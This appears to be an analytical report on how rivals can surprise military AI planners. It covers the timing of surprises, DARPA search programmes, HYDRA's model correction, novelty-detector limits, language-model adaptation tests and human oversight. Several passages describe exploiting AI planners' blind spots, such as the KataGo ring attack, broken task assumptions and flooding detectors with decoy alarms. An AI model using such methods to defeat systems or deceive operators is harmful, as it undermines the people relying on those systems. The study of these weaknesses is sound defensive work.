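| Learns quickly from an attack | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| Never falls for the same surprise twice | 0.8 | 0 | 3 | 3.95 |
| Rehearses possible surprises in advance | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1 | 4.05 |

Each surprise is worth less against a planner that updates overnight, as the poker program Libratus did during its 2017 match. But even if the planner learns perfectly after the first attack, the surprise loses only about a third of its value, because the first attack still succeeds.

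Rehearsal, by contrast, may let the planner fix its weakness before the rival has used the surprise. With that risk, the surprise is worth 4.05 points, not much more than the average roll of 3.5. Using it now gives up only 0.9 × 0.15 × 4.05 = 0.55 points of future gain, so even a roll of 1 is worth taking. The chance that the rival uses it in the first year rises from 67% to 100%.

A surprise that is about to expire could be dangerous in a crisis. If a rival learns that next month's version of the planner will fix the weakness, it loses nothing by using the surprise before then, so any gain is enough to justify an attack. If both sides hold surprises that are about to expire, each also has reason to fear that the other will attack first. Axelrod and Iliev leave this two-sided contest to future research, but they predict that more effort to find software flaws will lead attackers to exploit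 the ones they know about sooner.

If many headquarters run copies of the same planner, a surprise is worth more, because it may work against all of them before any can warn the others. But the repair will also reach them all quickly, which lowers stealth. In the model, raising all the stakes by 35% raises the value by 35%, which would make up for the fall from 5.77 to 4.29. Attacking ten headquarters with the same weakness could easily increase the gain per attack by more than that.

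The die also understates how much the largest events matter in international politics. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 points, the holder in the first example should wait for an 8 or higher. Against the planner that learns quickly, it should wait for a 16 or higher. Such a planner might predict its rival correctly through many minor crises because the rival was saving its surprise. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. A planner trained on those minor crises would be overconfident in the same way.

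### What the model leaves out

The 2014 model assumes the attacker loses nothing by using the surprise. If the attacker lost 2 points' worth of forces or money with each use, the best threshold would rise from 3 to 4 in the first example and from 1 to 3 against the planner that rehearses. The value against the rehearsing planner would halve, to 2.03. A surprise that uses up a lot of forces or money therefore gives its holder less reason to rush, even if it won't stay secret for long.

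Persistence and stealth are also hard to estimate. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped exporting rare earths, metals that electronics factories need. Japan released him within three days. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China acted too soon. It controlled 97% of the world's exports and could probably have kept this advantage for years, but using it led other countries to invest in their own production. Yet when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, it put strong pressure on the United States. The threat survived its first use better than Axelrod and Iliev expected, probably because new mines and refineries take years to build. For AI planners too, stealth depends on both how soon somebody understands the attack and how long the remedy takes.

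A government can also reveal a capability without using it. A weapon nobody knows about can't deter anyone, and an article in War on the Rocks adds that keeping a capability secret often costs money and has operational drawbacks. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the enemy may be unable to counter it. A surprise that works only because an AI planner has never seen it is a poor candidate for signaling, because revealing it gives the planner's owner what they need to fix the planner.

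### Who can find a surprise?

People usually suggest deliberate novelty as a way for a weaker side to beat an enemy with a better AI planner. But the stronger side can use AI to look for surprises too.

DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes an American programme that searches for "novel and surprising" courses of action. It simplifies military simulations so that they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, with up to 10,000 simulated actors. At those speeds, simulating a ten-day campaign takes between 9 and 86 seconds. The best plans then go to more detailed simulators and human reviewers. People can check only a few, so the programme is also developing measures of plan quality to narrow the list.

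Early in the programme, its manager called it "a pretty crazy idea" and said the team was still asking whether it could work, according to Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023). In the interviews, one contractor describes having military experts draw a flowchart of possible events, almost a thousand in one scenario, which the machine searches for good paths. It may find a combination that no officer has considered, but it can't use an action missing from the flowchart. Another contractor trains a fast imitation of a detailed simulator, and people have to judge which details the imitation can leave out. If they leave out one that matters, the machine may find a plan that surprises the enemy but then fails.

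Gamebreaker, an earlier DARPA programme, used AI to find imbalances and exploitable rules in simulations. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) presents this as a way to discover strategies that commanders might overlook. Some of these strategies may depend on errors in the simulator.

Finding a useful surprise is harder than finding a strange one. In *Project Report*, Rowe and Skalnes (2019) describe a program they wrote for the US Naval Postgraduate School that evolves designs for surprising military vehicles. It starts with random combinations of features such as weight, material and shape, changes or mixes the best ones, and scores the results for rarity, cheapness, effectiveness and difference from earlier designs. The top design in one run was a steel plate in space with a 1-horsepower engine. It weighed 10 kg and had a volume of 125 cubic metres, making it about 15 times less dense than air. Rowe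 and Skalnes meant the program only to suggest possibilities that planners had missed, and a better scoring formula would remove this design. But effectiveness is hard to score for a truly new weapon, because nobody has the data to do it accurately.

Today's language models contain far more information about what is physically and politically plausible. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* mentions experiments in which models generated and compared alternative attacks and responses over repeated simulations. In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) want teams of AI agents to continuously propose enemy courses of action "ranging from the probable to the improbable". They hope the agents will be less bound by military habits than officers are.

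Liikola and Blomvall are most interested in what they call paradigmatic surprise, an action the enemy can't make sense of with its existing ideas. Their main example is Crimea, where Russian soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament on 27 February 2014. More than two weeks later, Western media were still calling them gunmen or separatists, and Russia staged a referendum on annexation within 19 days. People devised that operation without AI. Liikola and Blomvall argue that AI could devise others, but they offer no experimental evidence. They also accept that surprise alone isn't enough. Argentina surprised Britain in the Falklands in 1982 and still lost the war.

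If AI does become good at finding surprises, the side with better models, more computing power and more accurate simulators will have an advantage in both finding them and guarding against them. But the weaker side needs only one surprise that works. If it finds ten promising ones, and the stronger side has independently prepared for 80% of all such surprises, the chance that at least one of the ten would work is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In practice the two sides may use similar models that suggest similar ideas, which would lower this figure.

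### Is it new to the enemy?

The weaker side in that example has an 89% chance of holding a surprise that works, but it doesn't know which one. If it picks one of the ten at random, the chance of success is only 20%. Suppose a successful surprise gains 6 points and each attempt loses 2 points, whether or not it works. The expected gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, which is less than the 2 points lost, so the attempt isn't worth making. The weaker side would need to be more than one third sure that the surprise was new to the enemy to come out ahead, and surer still if it could save the surprise for later.

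The side planning a surprise can try to improve its odds by studying how the enemy reacts. A small incursion might show whether the enemy's planner recognises a new type of drone. But the incursion uses up some of the novelty, and the reaction may be misleading, because the enemy's staff might overrule the planner or hide that they have recognised the drone.

Espionage would give a rival better information, though an update to the planner may make that information out of date. The rival also needs to know what the people around the planner know. The Type 93 torpedo surprised American crews even though their navy had received a report about it. A surprise can therefore work against an organisation that has the facts on file, but a rival can hardly count on that in advance.

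### Responses nobody can predict

The side using a surprise has no record of how the enemy's planner responds to an unprecedented move. The planner might do nothing, or wrongly classify a limited attack as the start of a much larger one. In the simulated nuclear crisis described earlier, language models often escalated when threatened and never gave way.

Suppose a surprise gains the rival 5 points nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it starts a wider war in which the rival loses 60 points. The average result is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5 points, even though the surprise usually works. If the rival instead estimates the chance of a wider war at one in 20, the average becomes +1.75 points. Without precedents, the rival has little basis for choosing between these estimates.

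In his model for timing a surprise, Axelrod assumed that using the surprise doesn't affect the stakes. That is reasonable for a spy who passes on one false report, but not for an attack that nobody has seen before, which can turn a minor dispute into a major war.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, had consequences its designers probably didn't expect. It avoided detection for 17 months, but then its code escaped and became public. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about six months. They weigh this delay against the harm of breaking the precedent against industrial sabotage by computer, which the attackers may not have considered properly. Iran soon launched cyberattacks, one of which hit 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

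A government that expects to do well by ordinary means has little reason to take such risks, but one that is about to lose may see a wider war as only slightly worse than the defeat it already expects. If defeat would mean a loss of 50 points, the wider war in the earlier example would add only 10, so even a surprise with a small chance of success may be worth trying.

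## How can a military that relies on an AI planner prepare for the unprecedented?

After losing its first jet in Scenario Zero, the blue side had to notice that something had changed, work out that the missiles now flew farther, and find a safer route, all without losing more aircraft. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at the others.

### Noticing that something is new

A novelty detector is software that flags situations unlike those in a system's training. Its alarms are hard to use because new situations are rare. Suppose 1% of situations are new, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 situations, it flags 9 of the 10 new ones and about 50 of the 990 ordinary ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

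Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem for software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a small network that records a million events a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every attack could flag only one in 100,000 harmless events. Axelsson expected that nobody would keep responding to alarms if there were 100 false ones a day. He also mentioned a belief among burglars that the best time to get past an alarm system is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

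An enemy could use the same trick on a headquarters. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check each alarm, checking the 59 alarms in the first example takes about 20 hours. An enemy could set off 100 more with harmless but unusual activity, such as strange formations or odd radio traffic. That would add about 33 hours of work and reduce the share of real alarms to about 6%.

Better detectors would help, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the most common kinds are flawed because they test for the wrong thing. Some check whether a system is unsure of its answer, and others check whether its internal description of the input is unusual. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat, because its training did not require it to learn the features that set aeroplanes apart. Li and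 colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard detector would flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5. Using a larger model, more data or several networks together did not remove the flaw.

Novelty detection also has mathematical limits. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a proof that every detector does no better than guessing on some kind of novelty. The proof doesn't show that an enemy could create that novelty with real weapons. According to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), perfect detection is impossible when new and familiar cases overlap, but a system can learn to detect new cases that are far enough from the familiar ones. If the agent receives only positions, Scenario Zero overlaps with familiar cases, so the agent can't detect it perfectly.

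In such cases a planner has to watch outcomes as well as inputs. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) describes a detector that uses a system's own learned model of how the world behaves to find changes quickly, with few false alarms. But the paper does not settle what the system should do next. Detecting that something is new also gives a planner little information about what it is. In the image tests of *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors separated familiar pictures from new ones well, but gave similar scores to very different kinds of novelty.

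### How HYDRA looks for an explanation

Many planning systems respond to a failed plan by making another one. This works if the failure came from bad luck or a faulty sensor reading, but if the planner's model of the world is wrong, it may calculate the same fatal route again. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a system that tries to correct the model before making a new plan. Its first tests were in games, including versions of Angry Birds and Minecraft.

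Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, adapted HYDRA to military simulators in 2024. Their version works in four steps:

1. **Predict.** HYDRA combines a surveillance drone's observations with a hand-written model of how weapons, aircraft and weather behave. It searches for a plan and records how the battle should end, for example with the target destroyed and every aircraft home.
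2. **Compare.** After the battle, it measures the gap between the expected and the actual ending. Important differences count for more, and a lost aircraft adds 10 points.
3. **Explain.** If the gap exceeds a threshold, HYDRA changes its model a little, perhaps by extending the missiles' range by one square of the map, and calculates how the battle should then have ended. It keeps changes that shrink the gap. If several explanations fit equally well, it chooses the one that changes the model least.
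4. **Re-plan.** It uses the corrected model in the next battle.

The third step is a limited form of abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation. HYDRA can do it because engineers have already listed the possible explanations. They chose by hand what the system may change: areas of bad weather, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, the range of each enemy missile and how much damage an enemy can absorb.

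### What the tests found

In the tests, F-35s had to destroy a radar station guarded by a missile launcher. The researchers introduced a novelty at a random point in each 20-battle campaign, using types from the SAIL-ON hierarchy. The baseline was the same planner without the ability to detect changes or correct its model. The table shows results after the novelty appeared, in the more realistic of two simulators.

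| Novelty | Target destroyed, baseline | Target destroyed, HYDRA | Aircraft survived, baseline | Aircraft survived, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Tougher target | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

HYDRA clearly beat a planner that never learns, but that is a weak baseline. Against longer-range missiles, the novelty closest to Scenario Zero, it saved most of the aircraft but failed to destroy the target in 91% of battles. That result would satisfy a rival who only wanted to protect the radar station. Against longer-range missiles in the simpler simulator, HYDRA destroyed the target every time but scored only 50% for aircraft survival.

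In another test, the researchers put a no-strike site close to the aircraft's target. The baseline hit the site every time. HYDRA hit it only 5% of the time, because its designers had told it to abort in such cases. HYDRA learned of the site from a news report after the battle, so someone else had detected it.

The ability to adapt came with worse performance in ordinary battles. Before any novelty appeared, the baseline always destroyed the target, but HYDRA did so in only 78% of battles in the missile-range campaigns and 83% in the tougher-target ones. Chao and colleagues say HYDRA's model did not yet cover all the simulator's normal randomness. HYDRA's false-alarm rates in these campaigns were 22% and 17%, exactly matching its rates of failure to destroy the target, so the false alarms and failures probably occurred in the same battles.

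HYDRA also sometimes succeeded for the wrong reason. When new enemy jets shot down its aircraft, it inferred that the ground missiles had a longer range, so it kept its aircraft farther from the launcher. That happened to take them away from the jets too. If the jets had been patrolling on the other side, the same mistake could have sent the aircraft towards them.

These tests were fairly easy for HYDRA because most of the novelties matched something on its list of possible changes. If a weapon worked in a way that wasn't on the list, HYDRA could find only a wrong explanation or none. It also adapts only after a battle ends. It needed three battles to find the bad weather, and a rival may need only one. Chao and colleagues planned to let HYDRA make richer changes to its model and adapt during a mission. Mohan and colleagues published the general architecture again in 2025, but no later military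 version appears to be public.

### Language models that notice and carry on

A language model doesn't need a fixed list of explanations, but it may not look for an explanation. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven models on computer tasks such as processing files. They first recorded how a strong model solved each task and which unstated assumptions its solution relied on, for example that it could save files in a certain folder. They then broke one assumption without telling the model being tested, and checked that the old solution failed and that another would work. A rival would try to beat an AI planner in much the same way.

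On the set with the highest ordinary scores, the average success rate fell from 84% to 53% after the changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 97% to 75%. Scores on the ordinary tasks did not reliably predict scores on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat the Chinese model Kimi-2.6 on the ordinary tasks, 94.5% to 92.7%, but scored 13 points lower than Kimi-2.6 after the changes.

In most failures, the model had noticed the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. Weaker models more often retried what had just failed, much as the agent in Scenario Zero sent more jets along the same route.

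When the researchers told the models exactly what had changed, the models recovered 72% of their lost performance on average. That is a reason for a military to spend on intelligence as well as on a better planner, although even a correct briefing didn't fully restore performance.

Training on changed tasks also helped, and it barely reduced success on ordinary ones. A small model that Singh and colleagues trained only on ordinary tasks solved 57% of ordinary test tasks and 11% of changed ones. When they replaced half the training tasks with changed ones, the model solved 56% and 28%. But on a harder set of tasks from another source, the success rate under changed conditions rose only from 2.7% to between 4% and 5%. None of the models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and mistakes in computer tasks are far easier to recover from than mistakes in battle, since a failed command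 rarely destroys anything.

### Limiting the damage meanwhile

The simplest precaution after an alarm is to stop, but stopping every time can give worse results than flying on. In Scenario Zero, a mission scores 1 for destroying the store without losses, 0.5 for aborting and 0 for losing a jet. Suppose every real alarm means the jet will be lost and every false one means the mission would succeed. If 15% of alarms are real, flying on scores 0.85 on average and aborting scores 0.5. Aborting scores higher only when more than half of the alarms are real.

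A second detector could raise that share. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 77% of the situations that both detectors flag are truly new, and aborting becomes the better choice. However, both flag only 81% of new situations, compared with 90% for one detector alone. Two detectors trained on the same data would probably share many mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

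*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a middle way for computer networks, in which the defender waits before acting on an alarm. Waiting is more dangerous in war, but a commander can do something similar by first sending an unmanned aircraft, or one jet instead of four, to test the enemy's response while putting less at risk. The test slows the operation, and an enemy who recognises it can hold fire until the rest of the force arrives.

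### Rehearsing surprises

A military can also expose its planner to some surprises before the enemy creates them. The program that Rowe and Skalnes wrote to design surprising vehicles searched about 1.4 million combinations of features. In one run, 19 of the 28 designs it listed were for use on the water's surface, and most of these were small, cheap craft without a crew. Three years later, Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet with explosive sea drones, which were much larger but similar in concept. The same list contained ship-shaped vehicles for use on land, and a naval officer in 2019 could not have told from the scores which idea to take seriously. Experts therefore need time to sort the scenarios that such a program can easily generate.

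Scenario writers may do better to start from existing equipment. Langan Riekhof and Lin think unplanned uses of technology are a greater risk than entirely new technology, which is less likely to cause surprise today because so much research is public. Soldiers now use hobby drones, built for aerial photography, to direct artillery and drop grenades. Language models can help write such scenarios. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) mentions a method that guides them with a structured database of military knowledge. The simulator must also be able to run the scenario, and *IFPV* notes that conventional wargames handle tactics poorly when their hand-written rules don't cover them.

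Rehearsing against an attack may not protect a planner even from similar attacks. KataGo trained against the ring attack but still lost to new versions of it. Rehearsal can also push a rival to use its surprise sooner.

### Plans that work in many futures

A planner can allow for surprises without predicting which will happen. In robust decision making, a method RAND researchers developed for long-term policy, analysts run several candidate plans through many simulated futures. They find the futures where a promising plan fails, look for what those futures have in common, then change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well in as many futures as possible, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

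Suppose a jet can pass a missile launcher at one of three distances. A wider detour uses more fuel and lowers the chance of success, even when no missile can reach the jet. These invented figures show the chance that the mission succeeds:

| Closest distance to launcher | Missiles reach 50 km | Missiles reach 60 km | Missiles reach 70 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 km | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 61 km | 90% | 90% | 0% |
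| 71 km | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A planner that treats the 50 km range as certain chooses the first route. If the range is still 50 km, the second route's chance of success is 5 percentage points lower than the first's, but the second is the better choice even if a 60 km missile is only one eighteenth as likely as the old one. The third route's chance of success is 25 points lower than the first's at 50 km. It beats the second only if the probability of a 70 km missile is above 22%, but its chance of success never falls below 70%.

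The method protects only against futures that a person or program has put in the table. Still, a safety margin meant for one danger may help with another. By keeping its aircraft far from the missile launcher, HYDRA also kept them away from enemy jets that were missing from its model.

### Several planners and a reserve

A surprise is less likely to fool several different planners than several copies of the same one. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which headquarters use similar AI systems and lose the variety of thinking that helps people to recognise something new. If a surprise fools each of three planners 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, it fools all three 0.8% of the time. But planners that learned from the same text and simulators won't fail independently. Different programs can also share a weakness, as when the ring attack on KataGo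 beat other Go programs.

Diversity can also reduce ordinary performance. Suppose the staff follows the majority of three independent planners, the best of which is right 90% of the time. If the other two are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. If they are each right only 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time, and the staff would do better to follow the best planner alone. It might still run the other two and look more closely when the planners disagree.

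A commander can hold a reserve without knowing in advance what it will be needed for. But holding back two of ten battalions weakens the attack by a fifth, and an AI planner that scores plans only against the known enemy will tend to count those two battalions as wasted. The military may therefore have to require a reserve as a fixed rule. The reserve is also useless if orders reach it too late, as happened to the French heavy tanks near Sedan in 1940.

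### Do people cope better?

The most common proposal for dealing with the unprecedented is to hand control to people, but there is little experimental evidence that they would do better. The best AI tool outperformed the human planners at Nellis, and the best models caught up with people within months at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. No published experiment appears to have tested a human staff and an AI planner against the same hidden surprise from an active enemy.

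People can adapt to surprises during a war, as Israeli forces did in October 1973. Egyptian anti-aircraft missiles kept Israeli aircraft away from the front for the first few days of the war, and infantry with guided missiles destroyed many of the Israeli tanks that counterattacked. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute points out that Israel had known about both weapons but had not foreseen how well Egypt would use them. Israeli units then mixed infantry with their tanks, found new tactics and passed on what worked. They had to improvise while taking heavy losses, and a smaller or slower army might not have had the time.

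The Modern War Institute article recommends practising for surprise. In one class at the US Army's staff college, officers played a board game about Waterloo, and halfway through the French received hot-air balloons that could observe artillery fire and carry infantry over the enemy's lines. In another exercise, a staff preparing an attack receives reports that a swarm of ground robots is overrunning its units as the time of the attack approaches. Such exercises take an hour or two and need little equipment. The article gives no measurements of whether they make staffs more adaptable, but staffs that practise probably do at least as well as those that never do.

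### Keeping the skill and the time to take over

People who usually follow an AI planner may be poorly prepared to take over from it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time. If that held for war plans, human reviewers would stop only 20 to 40 of every 100 bad ones. Bad plans would probably be harder to catch in a surprise, because they would not yet look wrong.

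Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to write down the reasons for their decisions, colleagues to routinely challenge those decisions, and headquarters to keep a way of working without AI. These steps take time that the planner was supposed to save. Officers will also lose the ability to work without AI if they never practice it, so they would need to plan some exercises entirely without it.

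Smaller staffs make it even harder for people to take over from the planner. Richards and Arrington note that a small headquarters can spread out more easily and gives off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. But spare people help a headquarters keep working when a network link breaks or it loses a section chief in a crisis. Richards and Arrington would therefore largely keep the people who coordinate information and are accountable for the result, and they propose trying the smaller staff at one headquarters first. A fair trial would include a day when the planner is unavailable and a day when it is confidently wrong.

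The benefits of independent judgment have to be weighed against its drawbacks. In a hypothetical example, two forces use the same AI planner. One always follows it, and makes good decisions in 95% of ordinary situations and 30% of new ones. The other checks every important plan, and makes good decisions in 60% of new situations, but delays and mistaken objections lower its figure for ordinary situations to 92%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

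If 1% of situations are new, the force that defers to its AI planner makes good decisions 94.4% of the time, and the force that does not defer makes them 91.7% of the time. Deferring looks better in almost any ordinary exercise. But the force that does not defer does better if a decision in a new situation matters more than about ten times as much as an ordinary one, which is plausible when a rival has saved its surprise for the decisive battle. It also does better if the rival can raise the share of new situations above about 9%. An armed force that judges its headquarters by average results will therefore tend to remove the checks it would need against a deliberate surprise.
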